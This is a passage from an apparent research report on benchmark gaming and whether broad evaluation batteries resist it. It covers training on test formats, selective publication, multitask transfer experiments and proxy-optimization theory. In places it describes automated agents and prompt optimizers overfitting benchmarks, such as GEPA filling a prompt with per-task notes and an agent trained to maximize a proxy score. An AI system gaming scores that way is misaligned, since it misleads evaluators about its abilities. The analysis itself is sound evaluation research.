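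One practice set, chosen for MMLU, closed the gap on all three benchmarks. So training on the test task takes more work as a battery adds formats, but hardly any more as it adds components in the same format. Ten more multiple-choice exams would add little to the developer's work, but a benchmark that requires a model to repair software would add a lot.

After equal practice, the average model moved 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and 4.8 in the MMLU ranking, and one model moved 21 places. Progress since November 2023, measured as accuracy for a given amount of computing power, shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size. These figures come from base models that are small by current standards, but the same pattern appeared in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

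Chen and colleagues also recommend equal practice, which they call tune-before-test, but it takes more work as the battery gets broader. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* applies it to 61 models on 24 benchmarks, which requires fine-tuning for 1,464 pairs of model and benchmark. The evaluator also needs practice data for every component and permission to train the models, which companies seldom give for their best ones.

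### Practice data made to order

Developers can go further and produce training data to match a particular list of benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, describes one way. The researchers ranked 10 million web documents by how closely each resembled any of more than 14,000 practice questions from ten benchmarks. They trained a small classifier on the results, ran it over the whole web collection, and kept the highest-scoring tenth. They removed text that overlapped with the test sets, so contamination doesn't explain the gains.

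Models trained on the selected text matched the average score of models trained on a strong general-purpose selection across the ten benchmarks, with only 35–55% of the computing power. They improved on nine of the ten. An eleventh benchmark would require only its practice questions and another run of the classifier, so adding benchmarks takes little extra labor. But the developer still has to divide a fixed amount of training text among all the targets, so the gain on each may shrink as the list grows. Aiming at these ten benchmarks also reduced the models' broader capabilities.

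In principle, a developer may not need practice data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes a method for evaluators that would also work for targeting a benchmark. The model first practices on a single question with a known answer, to learn the format. It then answers the benchmark's questions many times, and the training rewards each answer that agrees with the majority of its attempts. This requires the answer to only the first question. When the researchers trained models on half of one math benchmark, the models did almost as well on the other half, so they had learned the task rather than particular items.

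Before this treatment, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that various teams had fine-tuned for reasoning led the original by an average of 27 points. After every model received it, the gap almost vanished. An exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's output and kept its lead. Wang and Heckel also used the method on a benchmark of hospital diagnoses that had no training set. A developer could therefore target the next component with little more than computing time. But the method needs questions with short answers that can be compared, and a model that is usually wrong at the start may learn to repeat its mistakes.

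AI agents can already do some of this work. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a blog post by the researcher shash42, describes PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours on a single high-end GPU to fine-tune a small model for one benchmark. In most runs, the two best agents looked for worked solutions by a recent strong model and trained the small model on those. Targeting another component this way takes another ten hours. Training on a stronger model's solutions helps a company that is catching up more than one in the lead, which has no stronger model to copy.

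Practice gets expensive when the component is an agentic task. A multiple-choice question is a few lines of text, but an agentic task needs working software, realistic files and a reliable way to check the result. Heiner gives a hypothetical price of $15 million for 1,000 software tasks, assuming each takes an engineer 60 hours at $250 an hour. At that rate, practice sets of the same size and quality for all 41 benchmarks in Epoch's index would cost about $615 million. Surge sells this kind of work and has an interest in high estimates, and practice tasks can be rougher than test tasks. Still, of all the methods, practice has the cost that grows most clearly with the number of benchmarks.

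### Choosing which scores to publish

Selective publication requires no training. Its cost is close to zero and its value grows as more benchmarks become available.

Baack and colleagues collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular, the 2025 edition of the AIME math competition, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, and the tenth most popular in 24.5%. Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created.

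A company that publishes only its best results can make an ordinary model look better when it has more benchmarks to choose from. Suppose two models are equally good, and their scores on each benchmark differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the company publishes its ten best comparisons out of 40, its model will show an average lead of almost 4 points. If it publishes its ten best out of 200, the average lead will be about 6 points.

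This data doesn't prove that companies choose scores to mislead. A company that sells a coding tool has good reason to report coding scores. Baack and colleagues also looked only at announcements, and the technical documents that accompany a model often contain more results. But whatever the companies' motives, a reader who sees ten scores from one company and a different ten from another can't compare the models.

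The defense is for someone other than the developer to choose the components and run all of them, as HELM did. Developers can then choose only which version of a model to submit, and breadth works very well against that kind of selection. According to a chart that Heiner cites and connects to research on LM Arena, Meta privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, the luckiest will score about two standard deviations above the average on a single test. If the company has to choose by the average of 40 components with independent luck, that advantage shrinks to about a third of a standard deviation.

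### Whether developers can afford it

Defenders of breadth can reply that no company has the time and money to do all this for every component. This is most convincing when the components have little in common. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of LM Arena, found that training on conversations from the site raised scores on Arena-style evaluations but made little difference on MMLU, where all the models compared scored between 64.4% and 66.5%. A developer who wants to do well on both therefore has to work on both.

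The reply is weakest when components share a format or a source. In the first section's example, general improvement cost $30 million and became cheaper than targeting once a battery had more than 30 components. If a developer can instead target components by spending $5 million on a pipeline and then $50,000 per component, general improvement is cheaper only above 500 components. No well-known battery is that broad, and a battery with that many components would probably repeat the same few formats.

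The evaluator also has to pay for breadth. Heiner adds $5 million a year to his $15 million estimate to replace a third of the tasks as models outgrow them. Most organizations that build batteries have far less money than the developers they evaluate, so they will run out first if adding a component costs as much as targeting it. Breadth can work as a defense only if components cost less to create than to imitate. Hidden components can meet this condition because the developer doesn't know what to imitate.

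So the reply holds for small companies, for batteries with many agentic tasks that require separate expertise, and for batteries whose items the evaluator keeps private and replaces regularly. It fails for a large company facing a long list of public, short-answer tests, and most of the batteries in the first section are lists of this kind.

### The dispatcher

A developer with unlimited money could build a specialist for every component of a published battery and a small program, the dispatcher, that identifies which test a question comes from and passes it to the right specialist. Identifying the test is easy because benchmarks have distinctive wording and formats. The combined system would come first on every component, so it would rank first under any aggregation rule. Yet it would have no general capability and could not answer questions from outside the battery.

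The philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme machine in 1981. It holds a conversation by looking up a sensible reply in a table that covers every possible exchange up to a certain length. He used it to argue that good behavior alone doesn't prove intelligence. No one could build a table that large. The dispatcher is more troubling for evaluators because a large company could come close to building one.

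A dispatcher that sends each item to a specialist can still work when a battery has more components. A thousand components would need a thousand specialists, which takes a lot of work but is finite. How much the items vary matters more than the number of components.

A specialist can be a stored list of answers if the test items never change. When the evaluator writes new items of the same kind each time, the specialist has to be able to do the task, so a specialist for sums would need a calculator instead of a table of answers. The system is still narrow, but each of its parts can now do its own task.

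If the evaluator adds kinds of tasks that aren't on the public list, the dispatcher has no specialist to call. Suppose 1,000 kinds of tasks matter, and the developer has specialists for the 100 on the list. If the evaluator draws 20 of the 1,000 at random and keeps them secret, the dispatcher can handle about two. But if the evaluator picks its 20 kinds from the same sources as everyone else, and 90% of the kinds are already on the list, the dispatcher can handle 18.

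Tasks that combine skills are also hard for a dispatcher. A tax question may require reading a contract, finding the relevant law and building a spreadsheet. With 100 basic skills there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, too many to train a specialist for each. The developer would need a program that divides a new problem into parts, chooses a specialist for each and combines the results. Such a program would have some of the general capability that the dispatcher was supposed to lack.

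Baack and colleagues quote a similar point from a paper by Morris and colleagues that defines levels of general AI. Morris and colleagues argue that no one can optimize a system in advance for every possible use, so a general system has to be able to learn new skills. A battery of fixed tasks doesn't measure this ability directly, however broad it is.

### The Atari games

Reinforcement learning researchers faced a version of this with Atari video games. In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets a program play Atari 2600 games by reading the screen and choosing joystick moves. They wanted to encourage learning methods that work across many games without built-in knowledge of any one game. They tuned their own methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others, most chosen at random. This careful design kept researchers from adjusting a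 method to the games used to evaluate it.

Methods tested on the Atari benchmark were supposed to be general, but from the start each trained network specialized in one game. DeepMind's DQN, which made the benchmark famous in 2015, used the same network design and settings for 49 games but trained a separate network from scratch on each, so the one trained on Breakout could not play Pong. Later work settled on a standard set of 57 games, and researchers could see all of them while they designed their methods.

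Papers usually reported a single number. The score on each game was

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

so 0 meant random play and 100 matched a human tester, and the headline figure was the median over the games. With 57 games, the median is the 29th score in order. A program can fail completely on the other 28 without lowering it.

DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, had a median score more than 20 times the human level. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to find keys and avoid traps long before earning any points, and did almost as badly on a handful of other games that reward patient exploration. Researchers who looked only at the median had little reason to work on these games. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 finally beat the human baseline on all 57 games, but it trained separately on each one and needed tens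 of billions of frames of play for the hardest.

The fixed games also allowed a cruder kind of specialization. An Atari game responds the same way each time it receives the same joystick moves, so a program could do well on some games by memorizing successful sequences of moves and ignoring the screen. In 2018 Marlos Machado and colleagues recommended that the environment repeat the program's previous move at random a quarter of the time. The repeated moves spoiled memorized sequences, but programs that reacted to the screen could adapt.

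So 57 quite different games did not force anyone to build a general player. Researchers could target every game because one learning method worked for all of them, and each additional game took only more computing time. Scores on the benchmark were good evidence about the method, because one that learns 57 games without special adjustments will probably learn a 58th if it gets to practice. A language model developer with a pipeline that can prepare a model for any benchmark is in a similar position. High scores across the battery would show that the company is good at producing specialized models on demand, which is valuable, but a customer who uses the finished model on a new task doesn't get the extra training for that task.

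### Passing enough tests

The second reply in defense of breadth is that, past some point, it stops mattering whether a system is general or a collection of specialists. A system that can repair unfamiliar software, answer new legal questions, and plan unfamiliar experiments is useful whether or not one ability explains all three, and an evaluator who sees only its answers may be unable to tell.

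This reply holds for a customer whose work the battery covers, provided the items are fresh. A hospital that wants an AI model to summarize discharge notes doesn't need it to solve chess problems, so a specialized model would serve it well. The reply is also fairly strong when the battery includes hidden kinds of tasks and tasks that combine skills, because a developer can't pass those by preparing for each one separately.

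Scores on a fixed battery are weak evidence about tasks outside it. Finding no difference between two systems on 57 tests doesn't show that there is none. For example, a system that trains a separate network for each game can score well on both Breakout and Pong, even though its Breakout network can't play Pong. Evidence of broader ability has to come from tasks outside the list, and adding components provides it only if they differ from the old ones in ways the developer didn't expect.

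shash42 suggests a question that benchmark designers can ask before a release. Suppose someone trains a model on enough lookalike items for it to score 90%. What would the model still be unable to do? For a battery of forty multiple-choice exams, the answer includes writing a working program, running a long project, and noticing that a question has no correct option. The shorter that list of remaining failures becomes as an evaluator adds components, the less a customer needs to care whether the developer was targeting the battery.

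## Whether training on many tasks improves untested ones

The earlier pipeline example assumed that work on a battery's listed components doesn't improve performance on any other task. If it does, targeting those components is less harmful. Researchers can check the assumption by training on some tasks and testing on others they held back.

### A bound on performance on new tasks

In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011, first published in 2000), Baxter worked out when training on many tasks should help with new ones. The learner faces tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution, *Q*. In one example, each task is to tell one handwritten character from all the others. A learner who has seen many characters also learns that tilting a character slightly doesn't change which one it is, and this makes every new character easier. In an experiment Baxter cites, a system learned from 400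 Japanese characters how to measure the similarity of two images, then used that measure to learn 2,600 other characters.

The learner draws *n* tasks from *Q* and sees *m* examples of each. It then chooses a hypothesis space *H*, which is the set of rules it will consider for any task. Two error rates matter:

- er(*H*) is the average error on new tasks from *Q*, using the best rule in *H* for each task.
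- êr(*H*) is the average error on the examples from the *n* training tasks, again using the best rule in *H* for each.

Baxter proved that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

$$\text{er}(H) \le \hat{\text{er}}(H) + \varepsilon$$

as long as *m* is large enough and

$$n \ge \frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{8C}{\delta}$$

Here *ε* is the largest allowed gap in error between new tasks and training tasks, and *δ* is the chance that an unlucky draw of tasks breaks the guarantee. The capacity *C* is roughly the number of hypothesis spaces the learner can choose from, counting two as the same if they produce nearly the same errors. A learner with more options needs more tasks, because it is more likely to find an option that fits the training tasks by accident. The number of examples needed per task can fall as *n* grows, because the tasks share information.

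The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. The numbers are very pessimistic. With *C* = 1,000, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.1, the learner needs about 307,000 tasks. With 400 tasks, the formula allows a gap of 2.8, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem is useful for showing how the gap changes with the number of tasks and under what conditions, but it can't certify any real training program.

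The guarantee is also limited because er(*H*) assumes that the learner has found the best rule for the new task, which takes some examples of that task. The theorem therefore guarantees that new tasks will be easier to learn, but not that a finished model will do well on them without further training. It bounds only the average error across new tasks, so if the training error and *ε* are both 5%, up to a fifth of new tasks could still have an error of 50% or more.

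For batteries, the most important condition in Baxter's theorem is that training tasks and future tasks are both drawn at random from *Q*. Nobody draws benchmarks at random from the tasks people care about. Designers choose tasks that they can score automatically, that have public data, or that other researchers already use. Suppose 40% of the tasks people care about are easy to score, and every benchmark comes from that 40%. At best, the theorem then applies to those tasks and not to the other 60%, however many benchmarks the designers add. The earlier proposal from Truong and colleagues to draw test tasks at random from a private collection comes closer to meeting the condition, but only for the kinds of tasks in the collection.

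Later theory partly replaces the assumption that tasks are drawn at random with a requirement that they be diverse. In 2020 Nilesh Tripuraneni, Michael Jordan and Chi Jin analyzed a model in which each task applies its own simple rule to a set of features that all tasks share. Transfer to a new task is possible if the training tasks together use the features that the new task needs. If none of them depends on spatial layout, for example, a thousand more like them won't teach it. This justifies breadth better than Baxter's theorem does, because it requires the tasks to be varied, not just numerous. But an evaluator can't easily check the requirement, since no one knows which features future tasks will need.

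### Early experiments on the number of tasks

Generated video games come closest to meeting Baxter's conditions. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. For each game, they trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested them on new levels of the same game. Agents trained on small sets did much worse on new levels in almost every game. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

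The Procgen researchers also trained agents on levels that came in the same order every time, much as in Atari games. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. The games were the same in both experiments, so the fixed sequence is the likely cause. But each agent played only one game, so the results show how many examples it takes to learn one kind of task, not whether learning several kinds helps with another.

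In *Muppet*, Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues (2021) varied the number of tasks in an extra round of training for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They used between 10 and about 46 datasets, including ones for summarization, reading comprehension and commonsense questions. Each larger collection contained all of the smaller ones. They then fine-tuned every version on five datasets and compared it with the original RoBERTa.

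With fewer than about 15 datasets, the extra training made the model worse on four of the five. Past a threshold between 10 and 25 datasets, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the number of datasets. Aghajanyan and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier teams, who used about a dozen datasets, found little benefit from training on many tasks.

But all five test datasets were in every training collection, so this part of the experiment shows how extra tasks affect tasks the model has already trained on. The researchers found a similar pattern on two datasets that they had left out. On other tasks outside the collection, the small version of RoBERTa improved from 93.4 to 95.5 at dividing sentences into phrases but fell from 95.1 to 94.5 at parsing their full structure. The larger version improved at both. In every case the model also trained on the new task before the test, as in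 Baxter's theorem.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) removed this last step in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They rewrote 62 existing language datasets as written instructions, with ten wordings for each, and grouped them into 12 clusters such as translation and sentiment analysis. They then fine-tuned a Google model with 137 billion parameters on these datasets and called the result FLAN. To test FLAN on a cluster, they trained a version without any datasets from that cluster or closely related ones. They tested it using only instructions, without worked examples. With the best wording for each dataset, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets under the same conditions.

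They then held out three clusters and trained on one to seven of the others. Average accuracy on the held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. They added the clusters in only one order, from most datasets to fewest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of clusters from the effect of their content.

Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, however, got worse on held-out tasks after the same training, perhaps because practicing about 40 tasks used up their capacity. FLAN also improved on the original model in only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, which the model had already practiced in pretraining. Much of what transferred seems to be skill at following written instructions. The prompts for classification tasks listed the possible answers in both training and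 testing, so part of the gain may be familiarity with the format, as with training on the test task.

### Reinforcement learning across many environments

Recent experiments mostly use reinforcement learning, which needs an environment for each kind of task, meaning software that poses problems and checks the answers. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced 400 hand-built environments, including Sudoku, sorting lists of numbers, finding integrals and simulating short programs. Each can generate unlimited problems, which get harder once the model solves 90% of those at the current difficulty.

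The researchers set aside 50 environments at random and trained models on nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the rest. Performance on 2,500 problems from the 50 held-out environments improved consistently as the number of training environments grew. Because the split was random, the held-out environments come from the same distribution as the training ones, as Baxter's theorem requires.

A harder test used six outside benchmarks for math, coding and logic. Zeng and colleagues started with a strong 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already gone through more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average score by 3.37 points, while continuing its original training raised it by only 0.49 points and used more than three times the computing power. The new training used no data made for any of the six benchmarks, so the gain is evidence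 of spillover. It is modest, though, and all six benchmarks test the same step-by-step reasoning that the environments train.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a comparable result for an 8-billion-parameter model. One version trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems, and another trained on 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four environments, such as predicting a program's output or working out its input. The second version did better on competition math, which neither had trained on. The two versions differed in the source of their problems as well as the number of environments, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

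Tool use shows a similar pattern. *EnvScaler* (2026) describes a program that creates artificial software tools and tasks for agents to practice on. After supervised training on these, three models gained an average of 11.6, 8.7 and 4.3 points on three outside benchmarks of tool use. The paper attributes the larger gains to those benchmarks' emphasis on using several tools over several turns, which the artificial tasks also require. Smaller models had more trouble with unseen environments.

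Other studies found that training on a mixture of tasks prevents the losses that training on one task can cause. *Vero* (2026), on models that reason about images, compares training on one of six task categories with training on all of them. Training on a single category usually left scores on the other five unchanged or lowered them, though in one model training on spatial tasks raised science scores by 6.6 points. Training on all six removed the losses. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its model of that name, describes stable gains from training on 21 environments at once and severe losses on other benchmarks from training on a single environment.

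These two results give limited support to breadth as a defense. *Vero* tests only categories that were in its training mixture. The NVIDIA environments cover math, coding, science, chat, instruction following and agentic tasks, which are also the main subjects of popular benchmarks. Both results therefore show that a developer can train toward many components without sacrificing some of them, which would also help someone game a battery.

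Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, collected 200 environments that use images and trained agents on increasing numbers of them, keeping total computing power fixed. Adding environments sometimes improved performance and sometimes lowered it. Because of this limit on computing power, each added environment left less practice for the others.

In a separate comparison, a single model trained on a mixture of environments averaged 43.2, while separate models that each trained on one environment averaged 48.4. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the images with text descriptions of the same tasks, the gap shrank to 69.5 against 70.4. They also selected 30 environments that together covered all 72 core abilities they had identified, leaving out those that overlapped or interfered with others. Training on these 30 beat training on the full pool. The count of 72 depends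 on the judgment of GPT-5, which they used to identify the abilities, but the result agrees with the theory that the variety of environments matters more than their number.

### IFBench

Developers have heavily targeted IFEval, a popular benchmark of whether models follow instructions exactly. It has 25 templates for instructions that a short program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. Some models with only 2 billion parameters score above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, note that developers commonly create training data for this skill, and that the technical report for one NVIDIA model describes building such data from IFEval's own list of instruction types.

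Pyatkin and colleagues wrote IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new types of instruction, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They attached these to 300 previously unreleased user requests. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. The researchers conclude that most models overfit to IFEval.

The drop alone doesn't prove this, because the researchers deliberately chose challenging instructions, and a model with no exposure to IFEval might score just as badly on IFBench. Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained a model on 29 new types of instruction found in neither benchmark, then added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's own types. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score changed much less.

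Even a small change to an instruction seen in training could hurt performance. Models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences consistently did worse on a test with limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked as well as training on the test range alone, and often better.

Training on the combined 54 types did help with unseen ones. The table shows scores for Tülu, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

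| Version of Tülu | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 (general answers) | GSM8K (math) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| After the training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| With an added reward for general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | not reported | not reported |

The 19-point gain on IFBench is substantial, and it came on instructions the model had not practiced. But the researchers designed the 29 training types to build skills such as copying, counting and formatting, and the test measures the same skills with different instructions. The gain was also uneven. Scores rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on instructions about words, but only from 45.3 to 53.1 on instructions about counting.

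The drop in the AlpacaEval 2 score reflects a decline in the general quality of the model's answers. In one example, a request combined a math problem about a flower shop's prices with instructions to include certain words, and the trained model answered by repeating the required words over and over. Adding a reward for general quality restored most of the AlpacaEval 2 score but left the IFBench score only about 5 points above where it started. On a battery that included IFEval but nothing like AlpacaEval 2, training without that reward would look like a clear improvement.

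Two 2026 projects by other teams trained models with rewards based on checklists written by experts. Both also found gains on held-out instruction-following benchmarks, according to *LIFT* (2026), which introduces another benchmark for that skill.

### The two-phase Terminal-Bench study

Developers can also raise scores without changing a model's parameters, by improving the prompt and the software around it. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested whether such gains carry over. The researchers gave copies of an agent that runs on GPT-5.5 to three automatic optimizers. In the first phase, each optimizer had 200 attempts at 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. The researchers then added 10 hard tasks that the optimizers had not seen and tested every agent twice on each task. In the second phase, each optimizer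 had another 200 attempts, this time on all 22 tasks.

The paper reports pass rates for the 12 original tasks and for all 22 together, so subtraction gives the number of successes on the 10 new tasks.

| Agent | Original tasks after phase one (24 trials) | New tasks after phase one (20 trials) | All tasks after phase two (44 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 32 |
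| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 34 |

GEPA, which rewrites only the prompt, improved the agent on the 12 tasks and made it worse on the new ones. The prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, mostly through separate lessons named after individual tasks. When the second phase also trained on the new tasks, the agent's score recovered and the prompt grew to 195 lines. A developer who targeted a battery this way would always score well on the current version.

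Meta Harness, which edits the agent's code, made general repairs in its first phase, such as a better way to detect when a command has finished. These repairs helped more on the new tasks than on the original ones. RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Wang and colleagues credit this rule for RELAI-VCL's results, and suggest that a change that helps one task without harming others is less likely to be a shortcut.

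The researchers work for RELAI, the company that makes RELAI-VCL. They call its transfer result the strongest, which is true for all 22 tasks together, but Meta Harness did slightly better on the 10 new tasks. The differences are small for so few trials. GEPA's drop from 10 successes to 7 is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The prompt full of notes on particular tasks is stronger evidence of overfitting than the score.

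### What the successful cases share

The clearest difference is whether the model could succeed by memorizing answers or habits tied to particular items. In Procgen and RLVE, a program kept generating new problems, so memorizing solutions helped little. FLAN trained on dozens of datasets in many wordings. But GEPA had 12 fixed tasks and wrote notes on them, and IFEval gave developers 25 templates with narrow ranges of values. Procgen supports this explanation best because training on the same games produced general skill when the levels were random and almost none when their sequence was fixed.

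The number and variety of tasks also mattered, so fresh problems aren't enough by themselves. In *Muppet*, training on a small collection of datasets hurt performance, while in *RLVE* adding environments kept helping. But Zhu and colleagues got better results from 30 well-chosen environments than from 200, so past some point a developer gains more by choosing environments carefully than by adding more.

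The new tasks on which performance improved were also close to the old ones. Training on puzzles helped with other puzzles and with reasoning benchmarks, and practice with some tools helped with others. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that more tasks under one set of rules improve performance under those rules, but that an agent needs environments with different rules to learn to adapt when the rules change. Few of these experiments tested a distant task, and performance on one such task, AlpacaEval 2, fell after the instruction training.

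This pattern falls between the deep and contingent worlds, because work on one ability helps with related abilities but not with everything. It also changes the estimate in the pipeline example, where 80% of the improvement on a very broad battery was not general. If a quarter of the pipeline's gains carried over to tasks outside the battery, that share would fall to 60%, and if half carried over, it would fall to 40%. The fraction that carries over depends on the outside task. It is probably substantial for a new math contest after training on many kinds of math, and may be close to zero or negative for a task unlike anything on the list.

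A developer who targets a real battery can train in either of two ways. Training on widely varied generated problems for every component would probably improve many neighboring tasks. Training on lookalikes of each benchmark's items takes less work and may raise the published scores just as much. Adding components to a battery doesn't by itself make the first approach more attractive, but changing the items often and widening their range does.

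Most of the reinforcement learning experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than those that compete for first place on major batteries. If FLAN's results on model size still hold, larger models should transfer more of their training to other tasks, and these experiments would understate how much targeting a broad battery improves performance outside it.

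## What no component measures

In the transfer experiments, training mostly helped with tasks close to the ones a model had practiced. Training on the battery therefore does little for an ability far from every component, and it leaves the developer with less money and computing power to improve that ability. The argument for breadth depends on its fourth step, that the components represent the abilities that matter.

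### Omitted attributes under a shared budget

Suppose a school has a fixed number of hours in the week, and inspectors judge it only on reading and arithmetic. The head teacher can always raise the results slightly by moving an hour from music to one of those subjects, so music shrinks to the legal minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and tells an AI system to maximize a proxy, which is a score that depends on only some of them. For a battery, the attributes are a model's abilities, the proxy is the battery score, and the developer does the maximizing. The theorem has four conditions:

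- The attributes share a budget. A state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is a continuous function that rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute *k* has a floor *b*ₖ, below which it can't go.
- The score is continuous, rises with every attribute it counts, and ignores the rest.
- The optimization converges to a final state *s\**.

Every omitted attribute then ends at its floor:

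$$s^*_k = b_k$$

Optimization is not finished while an omitted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute a little would free some of the budget for a measured attribute, which would raise the score.

The shared budget matters most, because the proof relies on cuts to one attribute freeing resources for gains in another. If a developer can keep an ability without giving up gains elsewhere, it has no reason to let the ability decline. Convergence also matters, because the theorem describes only the end of the process. AI developers' budgets have grown from year to year, so a neglected ability could stay the same while others improve.

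Optimizing an incomplete score can also look good at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a website that recommends content and has four goals: advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety, and community well-being. Its designers include only two in the score. As the system optimizes this score, total value rises and then falls, whichever two they pick.

### A worked example

In an example constructed for this report, a developer divides a budget of 100 units among a model's ten abilities, each with a floor of 1. The model's value to its users is the sum of the natural logarithms of the ten abilities, so doubling any ability adds the same value whether it starts high or low. The battery score is the same sum, but only over the abilities the battery measures.

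If the battery measures all ten, the developer puts 10 units into each, and the value is 10 × ln 10, or 23.0. If it measures nine, the tenth falls to 1 and the others get 11 each, for a value of 21.6. If it measures five, those get 19 each, and the value is 14.7.

| Abilities measured | Value, floor of 1 | Value, floor of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Nine | 21.6 | 12.5 |
| Five | 14.7 | −31.1 |

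Breadth reduces the loss in both columns. But leaving out one ability with the lower floor causes a larger loss than leaving out five with the higher floor. How much a battery's gaps matter depends on how far a neglected ability can fall, and you can't tell that from the number of components.

Whether the developer's work does more harm than good also depends on the floor. Suppose the model starts with 5 units of each ability and half the budget unspent, which gives a value of 16.1. If the battery measures nine abilities and the floor is 1, optimizing the score raises the value to 21.6. This optimization leaves users worse off than at the start only if the floor is below about 0.004.

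### How far a neglected ability can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimization can reduce value without limit. This requires at least one omitted attribute to have a low enough minimum. It also requires that, for any level of value, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level.

Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the floor may not be that low, and that the second requirement excludes any measure of value that has a worst case. The objection changes the example a lot. If value is the sum of the square roots of the ten abilities, an ability at zero adds nothing but doesn't reduce what the others add. Even with a floor of zero, measuring all ten then gives a value of 31.6 and measuring nine gives 30.0, about 5% less.

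Neth proposes a simpler test of when optimizing a proxy is worse than doing nothing. Optimization makes things worse if some attribute the proxy omits is currently above its floor and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. The example meets this condition when the floor is 0.0001 but not when it is 1.

For a language model, the floor is the level of an ability that remains when the developer makes no effort to improve it. Pretraining on general text probably keeps the floor fairly high for skills such as summarizing an article. It is probably lower for habits that rarely appear in ordinary web text, such as admitting ignorance, and for abilities that later training can damage. For example, the instruction training described earlier made a model's general answers worse.

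### How spillover weakens the result

The theorem treats each floor as fixed. With spillover, work on the measured abilities also raises the omitted one, so its floor rises too.

In the example with the floor of 0.0001, suppose that each unit spent on the nine measured abilities also adds 0.05 to the tenth. The developer still spends almost nothing directly on the tenth ability, but its level rises from 0.0001 to 5. The value is then 23.3, and the best possible value with this spillover is 23.5, so the loss falls from 10.6 to 0.2. Even weak transfer to untested abilities protects users from the worst outcomes, which is one of the better arguments for tolerating gaps in a battery.

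This protection requires that work on the measured ability also improve the omitted one. A correlation between the two across existing models isn't enough. Neth notes that the theorem doesn't require people to value the attributes in the score, so it also covers a score they use only because it has tracked something they value. For example, a law exam may have tracked the quality of legal advice among past models. If drilling for the exam and learning to advise clients compete for the same budget, and drilling teaches nothing about advising, optimizing the exam score still drives the quality of advice to its minimum. We therefore can't conclude from the large general factor in benchmark scores that omitted abilities are safe.

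### Counting every ability at the wrong rate

A battery that measures everything people value can still lead developers badly astray. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade them off at different rates than people do. They prove that when the possible states are bounded, some such proxy leads to the worst of the states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. In one of their examples, an AI agent running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. It may still serve as many meals as it can and give up on satisfaction completely.

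In the ten-ability example, suppose the score is a plain total of all ten abilities, with a floor of 1, and one ability takes 1% less effort to raise than the rest. The developer puts everything it can into that one. The value is about 4.5, far worse than with a battery that measures only five abilities but weights them as users do. Real benchmarks are less extreme because scores stop at 100% and the last few points usually take the most effort, so developers have a reason to work on several abilities. Cross and colleagues show only that such proxies exist, not how likely anyone is to choose one.

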